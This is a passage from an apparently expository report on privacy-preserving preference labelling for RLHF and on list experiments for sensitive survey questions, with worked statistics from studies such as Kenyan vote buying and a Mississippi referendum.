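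The difficulty is that the maximum likelihood loss levels off, while the proof requires it to curve upward throughout the permitted range. On a record of A, a reward model that is very confident of B has only a slightly higher loss than one that is fairly confident of B, because a flip could explain the record. The corrected loss curves upward throughout that range at every epsilon above zero. This turned out to be a limit of the proof more than of the method, since Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, later used the same likelihood and proved a guarantee for every epsilon above zero.

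The extra error is much smaller if the company may see the raw labels and only has to protect what its trained model reveals. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Chen and Tan (2024) found in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* that, with enough data, this weaker protection left their algorithm's guaranteed rate of learning unchanged. It would not reassure raters who worry about the company seeing their labels.

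To keep more labels correct, Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, used a prediction of each label to decide how to randomize it. They proved that, if the prediction is accurate, no other method with the same epsilon keeps more labels correct on average. They tested the method on image classification and film ratings. It would be a bad choice for finding unpopular preferences, because it can keep more labels correct overall while erasing every dissenting one. With two options and epsilon at 1.1, whenever the prediction gives one response a chance above 75%, the method records that response whatever the rater chose.

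### A test on Anthropic's preference data

Wu and colleagues trained a language model, whereas the simulations by Chowdhury and colleagues used artificial data. Wu and colleagues studied KL-regularized training, in which developers maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal model is given by the formula described earlier, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β·r). In their analysis, n labels, each flipped with probability q, provide about as much information as (1 − 2q)² × n unflipped ones, and the shortfall from the ideal model shrinks in inverse proportion to that number. They also proved that no method can make the shortfall shrink faster in general.

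The experiment used 38,821 training pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's published dataset, with the existing labels randomized, to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model as a reward model. The model's scores were limited to between −5 and 5.

| Epsilon | Labels flipped | Equivalent number of unflipped labels | Win rate on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | about 100 | 53.0% |
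| 0.5 | 37.8% | about 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 2.0 | 11.9% | about 22,500 | 60.7% |

The model had a win rate of 53.8% before any preference training, and a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels had a win rate of 70.4%. Training at an epsilon of 0.1 therefore produced no measurable gain. The gain at 0.5 is also doubtful, because the margin of error is about two percentage points if each win rate is based on all 2,313 held-out pairs, but the gain at 2.0 is clear.

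The two models used different training methods, so the gap between 60.7% and 70.4% does not measure the loss from privacy alone. Wu and colleagues did not report results for their own method without flipped labels, which would have isolated that loss. They also analysed a method that collects new labels during training, but did not test it because the computation is impractical.

### Many labels from one rater

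An epsilon of 1.1 applies to one label, but a professional rater may produce hundreds. If a rater judges ten pairs on immigration and favours the same side every time, there is a 92% chance that more than half of the randomized labels will point to that side, even with separate coin tosses for each pair. The epsilons add up to about 11 for the ten labels, so in the worst case the odds can change by a factor of nearly 60,000.

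*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where the privacy guarantee must cover everything one person contributes. If each person gives m labels, randomized response must run at ε/m for each label. The table applies this to a total ε of 1.1 and uses the (1 − 2q)² rule to convert the result into the equivalent number of unflipped labels.

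| Labels from one rater | Flip rate needed | Unflipped labels with the same information, for all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 44.5% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 47.3% | 0.03 |
| 50 | 49.5% | 0.006 |

If a rater's total privacy protection is held fixed, collecting more labels from that rater makes the data less informative. Fifty labels from one rater hold about a fortieth of the information in a single label. Zhang and colleagues state the general result that error grows with the square root of m, the number of labels per rater. A developer who wants this guarantee from randomized response should therefore use one sensitive judgement from each of many raters, which is awkward for a vendor that trains a small staff and pays for weekly batches.

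Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, does not flip the labels. It calculates how each person's labels would change the model on average, removes people whose average is far from the others', and adds noise to the combined change. The upper bound on its error falls as each person contributes more labels. But the company has to hold the raw labels, so it can see each rater's choices. Removing outliers could also discard raters with unusual political views, though the researchers did not examine this.

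Experiments with AUP-RLHF used film reviews, with 10 labels from each of 2,500 users, and summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 labels from each of 1,800 users. After a two-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained with AUP-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the model before preference training 39% of the time at an epsilon of 3, and 63% at an epsilon of 8. The other private methods, including randomized response, did worse. An epsilon of 8 allows the odds to change by a factor of almost 3,000, so the setting that produced useful summaries gave weak formal protection.

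Training usually passes over the data several times. Ghazi and colleagues randomize each label once and reuse the result in every pass, which avoids the loss of privacy that comes from randomizing the same label again.

### Answers from the World Values Survey

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) applied these methods to topics that make people cautious. It used 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, gender, politics and morality. The researchers had a language model reword each question 20 times, then trained models to predict a group's median answer. They measured error as the average distance between the predicted and actual answers, as a share of the answer scale.

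They compared three ways of adding noise. Randomized response changed some of the medians. The exponential mechanism instead drew each label at random, with popular answers much more likely than rare ones. DP-SGD, a standard method for private training, left the labels alone and added noise to each training step. These are the best results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Lowest error | Epsilon at that error |
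|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0917 | none |
| Randomized response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 513 |

At an epsilon of 16, randomized response adds almost no noise. For a question with four possible answers, the chance of changing a label is about one in three million, and the training set had only 1,500 examples. Randomized response's small apparent advantage over training without noise must therefore come from something else, such as chance variation between training runs. The researchers made a single run with a fixed random seed, and the test set covers only 19 of the original questions. They also caution that equal epsilons don't mean equal protection across the three methods.

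A second dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, is more informative about strong protection. Qi and colleagues measured how closely a model's answers matched the spread of opinion in each country, with 1 as a perfect match. The untrained model scored 0.686 and the one trained without noise scored 0.843. With randomized response, the model scored 0.748 at an epsilon of 1, which changes about half of the labels on a four-option question, and 0.836 at an epsilon of 5, which changes about 2%.

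In the main experiment, the noise protects a group's median rather than any one person's answer. The attack that motivated the work was an attempt to identify which region's answers had trained a model. Someone who hesitates to tell an interviewer what they think about religion is worried about the interviewer, and the noise was added only after they had answered.

### Private labels and honest labels

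These papers treat the label that goes into the randomizer as the rater's true preference. The theoretical ones assume that it follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the real scores. In the immigration example, 45% of raters privately prefer A but 56% report it. If the company's software randomly flips a quarter of all the reports, about 53% of the records will be A. The corrected loss will take the reward model back to 56%, not 45%, because it corrects for the software's flips but not for the raters' false reports.

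The result would be different if the flips changed what raters chose to report:

| Situation | Share choosing A before the flips | Share recorded as A | Share after correction | Fitted r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flips labels and raters don't know | 56% | 53% | 56% | +0.24 |
| Raters know, and half of those who would conceal their view trust the protection | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50.5% | +0.02 |
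| Raters know, and all of them trust it | 45% | 47.5% | 45% | −0.20 |

The corrected loss works perfectly in all three rows, so a successful correction is not evidence that raters answered honestly. Randomization makes raters answer more honestly only if they know about it and believe it protects them, and if some of them would otherwise have misreported their views.

None of these studies tests whether that happens. Chowdhury and colleagues simulated their raters. Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used existing datasets, and Qi and colleagues used completed surveys. Nobody in these experiments learned of the protection before answering, so it could not have affected their answers. Apart from chance, accuracy could only fall as the noise increased, because the added privacy could not reduce concealment.

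The idea that randomization encourages honesty comes from survey research, as *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) notes before using the method to explain differential privacy. The same mathematics applies to both uses, but a randomizer on the company's server doesn't reassure raters the way a coin they flip themselves does.

Software can also add the noise before the data leave a person's computer. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) mentions a system in Google's Chrome browser that detects security problems and uses a form of randomized response to protect users' data. Rating software could randomly flip labels on the rater's computer, so that the company never received the original choices. An outside expert could inspect the program, although raters would still have to trust the expert.

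## List experiments: reporting a count instead of an answer

In a list experiment, respondents read several statements and report only how many apply to them. For a random half of respondents, the list also includes the sensitive statement. Someone who answers "two" hasn't said which two, so they can count the sensitive statement without admitting to it. A list experiment never asks anyone to say something false, whereas randomized response depends on people obeying a chance device even when the result requires them to report the opposite of what they think. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced list experiments in her 1984 dissertation as the item count technique, and they are now by far the most popular indirect method among political scientists.

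### Vote buying in Kenya

After Kenya's 2007 election, the political scientist Eric Kramon wanted to know how many voters had taken money from politicians. According to *Survey List Experiment Details* (2017), trained interviewers from a survey firm questioned a national sample of about 2,000 people in Kiswahili.

A control group heard four statements about the campaign: politicians had put up posters in their area, they had read a newspaper almost every day to follow the campaign, they had met a politician personally to discuss his or her candidacy, and they had discussed the campaign with a chief or another traditional leader. The interviewer asked how many of the statements were true for them, and told them not to say which. A second group heard the same four statements and a fifth, that they had received money from a party or politician. For a third group, the fifth statement was that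 they had voted for a party or politician because of money they were given.

Blair and colleagues reproduce the counts:

| List heard | Said "one" | Said "two" | Said "three" | Said "four" | Said "five" | Number of people | Mean count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | not possible | 622 | 1.73 |
| With "received money" | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 653 | 1.93 |
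| With "money influenced my vote" | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 569 | 1.96 |

Random assignment makes the average number of harmless statements that apply roughly equal in all three groups. Each person who counts the fifth statement adds one to their group's total, so the difference between the means estimates the share of people to whom it applies:

$$\hat{s} = \text{mean count with the sensitive statement} - \text{mean count without it}$$

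Before rounding, the difference is 0.204 for receiving money and 0.235 for being influenced by it. The estimates are therefore 20% and 23.5%, each with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Kramon also asked people directly. The share who admitted receiving money was close to the list experiment's estimate, but the share who admitted that it had influenced their vote was clearly below the estimate. This suggests that people were embarrassed to have sold a vote but not very embarrassed to have taken the money.

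The two list estimates can't both be exactly right, since nobody can vote a certain way because of money they never received. Chance could easily explain the three-point difference, and Kramon's *Electoral Clientelism in Kenya* gives about 20% for both. The published counts start at one and leave out 83 of the 1,927 people in the survey. Some of those 83 may have answered "none", which would change the means slightly.

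### Two assumptions

The estimate is a share of people only if two assumptions hold, which Blair and colleagues set out in the supplementary materials for *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*. Respondents must count the sensitive statement truthfully (the "no liars" assumption), and its presence must not change how they count the other statements ("no design effects"). For each person, this means that

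$$V = W + T \times X$$

where V is the reported count and W is the count the person would give for the harmless statements alone. T is 1 if the list includes the sensitive statement and 0 if it doesn't, and X is 1 if that statement is true of the person and 0 if it isn't.

People are most likely to give a false count at the ends of the scale. A Kenyan who had done all four harmless things and had also taken money would have to answer "five", which reveals that they took the money. That person has as much reason to lie as in a direct interview, and may say "four" instead. Where the embarrassing answer is "no", as with a question about having voted, a count of zero is equally revealing. In the Kenyan control group, 4.0% of people counted all four statements, and 1.8% of the "received" group counted five. Apart from sampling error, people avoiding "five" could therefore account for at most about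 two percentage points of concealment.

Like other methods that hide individual answers, a list experiment doesn't help with self-deception. The sensitive statement also appears in full, so people who find it offensive may react as they would to a direct question.

The assumption of no design effects can fail in several ways. People may count differently because the list is longer. They may also judge the statements against each other, so that meeting a politician no longer seems worth counting when the list also includes taking a bribe. Some may lower their count to make clear that they are not including the sensitive statement. If one in ten people who see the long list lower their count by one, the estimate falls by 10 percentage points, even though the sensitive statement applies to none of those who lowered it.

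### Miscounting and careless answers

Honest people can also get the count wrong. Kramon and Keith Weghorst tested this in Kenyan slums and reported the results in the newsletter of the American Political Science Association's Experimental Section (2012). They asked how many of five foods people had eaten in the past week, and how many of five everyday activities involving numbers, such as sending money by phone, they had done in the past month. About five minutes later, interviewers asked about each item separately. On both lists, more than 40% of the counts did not match the separate answers, although nobody had a reason to hide what they had eaten. Kramon and Weghorst concluded that many people had given a number that seemed reasonable instead of counting.

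Wrong counts bias the estimate only if they affect the two groups differently. If people miss or add a harmless statement equally often in both groups, the errors cancel on average and only make the estimate noisier. People who choose a number at random do bias the estimate, because the longer list gives them a wider range. With three harmless statements, random numbers from 0 to 3 average 1.5, while random numbers from 0 to 4 average 2. The difference of 0.5 is the same as if half of these people held the sensitive view, so they pull the estimate toward 50%, as random answers do in the crosswise model. If 5% of people hold a view and a fifth of respondents choose numbers at random, the estimate is 14%. If that fifth always answer "two" whichever list they see, they add nothing to the difference between the groups, and the estimate is 4%.

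Some respondents never get the protection the list is meant to give, because they tell the interviewer which statements they are counting. Kao and Lust found in *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying* that people in three countries revealed their answers to individual statements more than half the time, especially if they were older or less educated. A rater typing a number on a screen is less likely to reveal individual answers.

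The effort of counting may also explain a result from rural Ethiopia. *Using a List Experiment to Measure Intimate Partner Violence* (2022) surveyed extremely poor women and found that the list gave lower estimates of violence than direct questions. Few women would probably invent such violence in a direct interview, so the lower estimates more likely reflect a problem with the list.

### Choosing the harmless statements

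Researchers can avoid many counts that reveal a respondent's answer by including one statement that applies to most people and another that applies to few. Longer lists protect privacy better, but they also make the counts more variable and the task harder.

Estimates are more precise when the non-sensitive statements tend not to apply to the same person. If two unrelated statements each apply to half of the respondents, the variance of the count is 0.5. If exactly one of them applies to every person, as with "I was born in the first half of the year" and "I was born in the second half", everyone's count is one and the variance is zero. But then anyone who reports two on the long list reveals that the sensitive statement applies to them. Negative correlation therefore helps only if it leaves some doubt about how many of the non-sensitive statements apply to each person.

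Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) followed much of this advice in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, a survey of workers on Prolific, the marketplace where Wu recruited raters. The sensitive statement was "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." The researchers ran two pilots to find harmless statements and put one common, one moderately common and one rare statement on each list. One harmless statement was that the worker had recently started a study but decided not to submit it. Workers had to get a practice count right before they could continue.

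Researchers can keep both lists the same length by adding a placebo item to the control list, a harmless statement that is false for everyone. It doesn't change the control group's correct counts, so the estimator stays the same. Careless respondents who enter random numbers now give the same average in both groups, so they pull the estimate toward zero instead of toward 50%. In the example above, the estimate would be 4% instead of 14%. However, an absurd placebo may make people take the survey less seriously, and a placebo can't reproduce the effect of seeing a sensitive statement next to the others.

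### Testing the assumptions

Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai proposed a test in 2012 that needs only the table of counts. In the Kenyan data, 46.6% of the control group counted one statement, compared with 36.0% of the "received" group. If both assumptions hold, adding the fifth statement can only leave a person's count unchanged or raise it by one. The missing 10.6% must therefore be people to whom one harmless statement applied and who had also received money. Repeating this step up the scale gives the rest of the table:

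| Harmless statements that apply | Received money | Did not receive money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 32.2% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.2% |

These figures estimate shares of people, which can't be negative. If one were further below zero than chance would explain, at least one assumption would be false. All eight are positive, so the Kenyan list passes this test.

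The test misses many violations. If another 5% of the "received" group had said "one" instead of "two", the estimate would have dropped from 20% to 15%, but every figure in the table would still have been positive. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) explains that truthful counting is especially hard to check because researchers observe neither the respondent's answer to the sensitive statement nor the true answer.

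This may help explain why assessments of the method conflict. Blair and colleagues found that 160 of 166 list experiments passed the test, but they warn that researchers may not have published or shared experiments that failed. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) used a different evaluation method and found that most of the applications it examined violated the assumptions. It lists misreporting, groups that were not truly random, and reactions to the sensitive statement as possible causes.

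Asking the sensitive question directly as well allows another check. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, note that people who openly say yes to the sensitive question have no reason to leave it out of their count. Among those people, the long list should therefore raise the average count by exactly one. They tested this on five topics with 500 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, asking the direct questions first. The increase was only 0.79 for a question about public transportation and 0.70 for one about watching CNN, and neither shortfall is likely to be due to chance. Neither topic is embarrassing, so people probably miscounted or judged the statement differently when it was part of a list.

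Another 514 workers saw the lists first, and all five topics passed. But seeing the lists first seemed to affect the direct answers. Workers whose list included CNN were 13 percentage points more likely to say afterwards that they watched it, and a replication found the same effect. The researchers recommend randomizing which kind of question comes first.

### The cost in precision

Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate when half of N respondents see each list and s is the true share:

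$$\text{Var}(\hat{s}) = \frac{s(1-s) + 4\,\text{Var}(W) + 4\,\text{Cov}(W, X)}{N-1}$$

The s(1 − s) term is again the same as for a truthful direct question. The 4 Var(W) term is much larger and comes from comparing two half-samples whose counts vary for reasons unrelated to the sensitive statement. The covariance term is positive if people who count more of the harmless statements are also more likely to hold the sensitive view.

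In past studies, the variance of the harmless count averaged 0.75 and the covariance 0.025. If half of the population holds the view, the numerator is 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35. With 2,000 people, this gives a standard error of 4.09 percentage points, compared with 1.10 points for a direct question with a bias of 10 points. The list's variance is about 14 times as large, so a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers. By the same formula, the list's variance is also about three times that of Warner's spinner with p at 0.75, if everyone follows the instructions in both.

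As with randomized response, the added noise is worth accepting only if direct answers are biased enough. Blair and colleagues compare the methods by total error, which combines bias and sampling error. In their corrected figures, published in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list has the lower total error if the direct question's bias is above 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 people, or 3.9 points with 2,000. In the immigration example, direct answers are off by 11 points, while a list experiment whose assumptions hold would typically miss by about 6 points with 1,000 raters. If the direct bias were only 3 points, the list would be less accurate than the direct question.

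Showing that a bias exists takes more people than estimating the share more accurately. With 1,000 people, a developer has an 80% chance of detecting a gap between direct and list answers only if it exceeds 16 points, so they would probably miss the 11-point gap. Even 2,000 people are too few to detect a 10-point gap reliably. Finding out whether a view is more common in one group of raters than another is harder still. The difference would have to exceed 20 points with 2,000 people, or 18 points with 3,000.

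### Getting more precision from each respondent

Miller noticed the precision problem in 1984 and proposed the double list. Researchers write two lists of harmless statements, A and B. Everyone answers both lists, but half of the respondents see the sensitive statement on list A and half see it on list B. The researchers then average the estimates from the two lists. This roughly halves the variance because every respondent now sees the sensitive statement once.

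The gain is larger if people with high counts on one list also tend to have high counts on the other. The average of the two estimates can be written as

$$\hat{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\text{mean of }(V_A - V_B)\text{ in group 1} + \text{mean of }(V_B - V_A)\text{ in group 2}\Big]$$

where V_A and V_B are one person's counts on the two lists, and group 1 sees the sensitive statement on list A. Subtracting one count from the other removes whatever the two harmless counts have in common. The two lists also provide a check, since something is wrong if their separate estimates differ by more than chance allows.

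Sehgal and colleagues used this design with 1,996 Prolific workers and asked another 504 directly whether they had used AI on a study. The list estimate was 14.2% (95% interval 9.7% to 18.7%) and the direct estimate was 11.3% (8.7% to 14.3%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The list estimate was less precise despite having nearly four times as many respondents, though its variance per person was less than a third of what Blair and colleagues' averages imply for a single list. The agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either figure is right. Chat histories donated by 408 other workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, showed that 68% had used it on a study at least once.

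Another approach is to ask everyone the direct question too and use the list only for people who say no. The combined estimate proposed by Aronow and colleagues is

$$\hat{s} = y + (1-y)\,d$$

where y is the share who say yes directly and d is the difference in mean counts among those who say no. In their first experiment, 11% said directly that Muslims should not be allowed to teach in public schools. Among the rest, the list difference was about 9%, which gives a combined estimate of 19%. The variance was 15% lower than with the list alone. For support for nuclear power, which 66% expressed directly, it was 67% lower. The gain is therefore smallest when few people admit to the view, which is when researchers are most likely to want a list.

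This combination assumes that nobody falsely says yes to the direct question. If some people do, the estimate is too high. Aronow and colleagues note that moderates may feel pressure to support Muslim teachers in liberal areas and to oppose them in conservative ones. Raters who lean in opposite directions because they have different referents in mind would violate the assumption in the same way. Aronow and colleagues also advise against adding the direct question where an honest yes could put someone in danger.

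Blair and colleagues collected the gains reported for each design. The right-hand column applies those gains to the 28,000 people a standard list would need.

| Design | Reduction in variance | People needed to match 2,000 direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list | none | 28,000 |
| Advice on choosing harmless statements | 40–55% | 12,600–16,800 |
| Double list | 50% | 14,000 |
| List combined with a direct question | 12–50% | 14,000–24,600 |
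| List combined with known totals | 88% | 3,400 |

The last row comes from a study of an anti-abortion ballot measure in which the researchers knew the actual vote totals. Developers have no such totals for raters' private preferences.

Regression models can also improve precision by using what researchers know about each respondent. Corstange (2009), in *Sensitive Questions, Truthful Answers*, developed an early one, called LISTIT, and tested it in Lebanon. It requires asking the control group about each harmless statement separately, so that the model can predict how the others would have answered. Imai's models, published in 2011, work with ordinary lists. They treat the expected count as

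$$E[V] = g(x) + T \times f(x)$$

where x stands for characteristics such as age and education. The function g predicts the harmless count, and f predicts the probability that the sensitive statement applies. If x explains much of the variation in the harmless counts, less noise remains in the estimate of f. Imai's maximum likelihood version also uses how often each count occurs instead of only the average.

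Blair and colleagues say that these models may be more precise than a simple difference in means, but give no figure for the gain. The models require more assumptions. If g has the wrong form, for example, errors in predicting the harmless count can end up in the estimate of the sensitive view. The maximum likelihood version also treats the highest possible count as proof that the sensitive statement applies, even if a careless respondent picked that number at random.

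A regression doesn't make up for a small sample. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (Boto-García and Perali, 2023) used a list with 266 people in northern Spain and estimated that 44% had considered leaving their partner. It also reported differences by sex, income, education and whether the couple had children. If the list was as noisy as the average one, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points for the whole sample and wider for each subgroup.

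### Why a list can't provide an individual's answer

The estimate comes from comparing the counts of two groups, so it can't be made from one person's count. A Kenyan who answered "three" on the long list may have taken money and done two of the harmless things, or taken no money and done three of them. To tell which, a researcher would need to know that person's count without the fifth statement.

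An observer can still learn something from a count. The Kenyan shares above imply that someone who answered "two" on that list had a 25% chance of having received money, compared with 20% for the group as a whole. The chance rose to 38% for "three" and 53% for "four". The 12 people who answered "five" had all received money, if they counted correctly. A double list gives an observer two counts from each person, which may reveal more if people usually count a similar number of harmless items on both lists.

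List experiments are less useful for training than randomized response because a count, such as three, doesn't show which of two responses a rater prefers. In randomized response, a rater who clicks according to a coin toss still produces a preference label with a known chance of being wrong, which a corrected loss can use. Regression on the counts from a list experiment can estimate how common a view is among raters of a certain age or nationality, but not whether a particular rater holds it.

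## How large the measured gaps are, and checks against known answers

A single list experiment is usually too imprecise to show whether people are concealing a view, but pooling a few hundred can indicate how large the gap tends to be. Blair and colleagues pooled three decades of list experiments. They searched academic databases, data archives and seven years of political science conference programmes for work available by the end of 2017, and found 487 list experiments in 154 papers. They could obtain both a list estimate and a direct estimate for 285 of these, and kept the 264 in which theory predicted that people would over-report or under-report the sensitive item.

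### Three decades of list experiments

For each experiment, the measured gap is the direct estimate minus the list estimate. If 30% of people admit to something when asked directly and the list estimate is 38%, the gap is −8 percentage points, which suggests under-reporting.

A simple average of these gaps would give a study of 300 people the same influence as one of 3,000. Blair and colleagues instead used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true gap differs from study to study and that sampling error is added on top. Each study gets the weight

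$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

where σ is the standard error of that study's gap and τ is how much the true gaps vary between studies. If τ is 8 points, a study with a standard error of 4 points counts 2.6 times as much as one with a standard error of 12. If the true gap were the same everywhere, it would count nine times as much. The model also estimates how widely the true gaps are spread, which is more useful than the average to someone planning a new survey.

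The article misstated several results in its text. The figures below come from its results table, which matches *Errata*, a later list of eleven corrections.

| Topic | Expected error | Studies | Average gap (points) | 95% interval | Middle half of true gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Over-reporting | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 | +5 to +24 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Under-reporting | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 | −16 to 0 |
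| Vote buying | Under-reporting | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 | −14 to −3 |
| Having voted | Over-reporting | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 | 0 to +13 |
| Racial prejudice | Under-reporting | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 | +1 to +7 |
| Religious prejudice | Under-reporting | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 | −5 to +2 |
| Negative attitudes to gays and lesbians | Under-reporting | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 | −8 to +6 |
| Positive attitudes to gays and lesbians | Over-reporting | 5 | −2 | −19 to +14 | −12 to +8 |
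| All topics | Under-reporting | 196 | −4 | −5 to −2 | −11 to +4 |
| All topics | Over-reporting | 68 | +12 | +8 to +15 | +3 to +20 |

The largest average gap is 14.2 points, on questions about support for authoritarian regimes, where respondents may fear prison as well as disapproval. People under-reported vote buying by 8.4 points on average. For all three kinds of prejudice, the average gap can't be distinguished from zero. Slightly more people expressed racial prejudice when asked directly than the list estimates implied, which is the opposite of what under-reporting would produce.

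The results on prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who offered two explanations. People may hold the views they report, at least on the questions researchers have tested, or the lists may not have hidden their answers well enough for them to admit to other views. An average near zero can also result from gaps in opposite directions that cancel out. In a 1994 American survey, the gap was about −10 points for opinions on racial policy and about +10 for personal matters such as interracial dating. Questions about policy are closer to what a rater judges in the immigration example.

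The method's imprecision also limits what we can conclude from a result near zero. In 98 of the 264 experiments, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate than the list. Only 59 were large enough both to improve on the direct question and to detect a typical bias reliably. Blair and colleagues therefore suggest reading the evidence cautiously, as ruling out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most topics but not smaller ones. Most of these experiments could not have detected a gap of 5 points, which would matter to a developer.

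### Missing studies and later evidence

Many scholars told Blair and colleagues that they had run a list experiment, found nothing, and not tried to publish it. If most of the unpublished studies found no gap, the published averages are too large.

Publication bias could also have shrunk the measured gaps for some topics. One study in the collection was meant to show that "shy" Trump supporters had not distorted the polls in 2016, so its author had no reason to hide a result near zero. Blair and colleagues did not use the standard statistical checks for publication bias, because the studies had different aims and it was often unclear which result would have been easier to publish. The omissions seem more likely to have inflated the gaps than to have shrunk them.

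The data can't show whether people have become more guarded since 2017. Braghieri's campus experiments, which ran until 2023, found only small shifts. But they measured the effect of an audience, so they would have missed any concealment that continued in private.

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later meta-analyses, by Ehler and colleagues (2021) and by Li and Van den Noortgate (2022), also found that lists produce higher estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions, on average. As with the crosswise model, higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

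These results do not isolate the effect of answering online. Blair and colleagues recorded how each survey was conducted, but they could not separate the effect of an interviewer from the effect of the topic, because researchers had used different methods for different topics.

### A referendum with a known result

To find out which method is most accurate, researchers need a sensitive question with a known answer. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro) used a 2011 Mississippi referendum on whether the state constitution should declare that life begins at conception. In a telephone poll the day before the vote, 44% of likely voters said they would vote no and 11% were undecided. The actual no vote was 57.6%. The poll had no similar error on anything else on the ballot.

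The researchers surveyed 2,655 people by telephone, all of whom had voted according to public records. They chose 19 counties where the no vote was unusually high given how well the Republican candidate for governor had done, because voters there seemed most likely to hide a no vote. The measured errors are therefore closer to a worst case than to an average. The official no vote in those counties was 65.3%.

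Most respondents answered one or two indirect questions and then the direct one, while a small group got only the direct question. There were three indirect methods:

- **List experiment.** The harmless statements were that the person had discussed politics with family or friends, voted for Governor Phil Bryant, paid union dues, and given money to the Tea Party, a conservative movement. The sensitive statement was that they had voted yes in the referendum.
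- **Randomized response.** After a practice question, respondents said "yes" if a private coin toss had landed heads or if they had voted yes. Otherwise they said "no".
- **Endorsement experiment.** Respondents rated Governor Bryant. For a random half, the interviewer mentioned that he had campaigned for the amendment. If this lowers his rating, some people presumably oppose the amendment.

In the randomized response question, only a no voter whose coin landed tails should say "no". Of those who answered, 31.6% did, and doubling this gives an estimated no vote of 63%, about two points below the official result. The endorsement experiment needs a statistical model to turn a change in the governor's rating into a share of voters. Its advantage is that nobody reports a sensitive view, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about the ratings.

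The researchers also estimated each county's result and compared it with the official one. The table shows the estimates weighted to match the voting population. The typical error combines bias with variation between counties.

| Method | People asked | Gave no answer | Average error in the no vote (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | 19% | −23.6 | 24.2 |
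| List experiment | 1,352 | 2% | −14.9 | 16.8 |
| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | under 1% | +6.9 | 11.8 |
| Randomized response | 943 | 13% | +4.0 | 7.5 |

Randomized response came closest to the known answer despite having the smallest sample. When Rosenfeld and colleagues compared the methods using samples of 940 each, the direct question was the most precise, followed by randomized response. The endorsement experiment's standard errors were about twice as large as those of randomized response, partly because it covered only one politician.

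### How much of the Mississippi error was concealment

False reporting doesn't explain all of the direct question's error of about 24 points. The direct estimate leaves out the roughly 17% of respondents who said they didn't know how they had voted, the 2% who refused to answer, and the 5% who said they had not voted on the amendment. The list and randomized response methods estimate the share who voted yes and count everyone else who answers as a no voter.

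If the direct question had counted people the same way, its estimate of the no vote would have risen from 40% to 55%. The remaining shortfall of about 11 points is a better measure of how many people falsely claimed to have voted yes. Many of the others may have been no voters who preferred to avoid the question. On a rating screen with no option to skip, such people would have to pick a side, and some would presumably pick the safer one.

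On the short list, 2.0% of people counted all four statements, but on the long list, 5.0% counted all five. Anyone who truthfully counts five must have done all four harmless things, so the second share should not be larger than the first. The difference was too large to be chance, and the list failed the test of its assumptions. Random counts may have contributed to the list's error, but they pull an estimate toward 50%, so they can't be the only reason the simple list estimate of the yes vote was 56% when the truth was about 35%.

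Some respondents also made mistakes under randomized response. On the practice question, they had to say "yes" if a first coin had landed heads or if they had voted in the election. All of them had voted, so all should have said "yes", but about 8% said "no". If these people were answering at random, about 16% of the sample was doing so, since half of random answers would be "yes". Random answers raise the estimated no vote, because half of them are "no" and the estimator doubles that share. Random answering at this rate would have raised the direct question's 40% to about 50%. The actual estimate was 63%, so random answers alone probably don't explain the method's success.

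It is also doubtful that all respondents tossed the coin, since 65% of those willing to say how the first coin had landed reported heads. The effect on the estimated no vote depends on what people who didn't toss it did instead. Someone who imagines heads says "yes" and lowers the estimate, while a no voter who ignores the coin and answers truthfully raises it. Under one assumption about such people, Rosenfeld and colleagues put the no vote at 54.9%, which is 10 points too low but still more accurate than the direct question.

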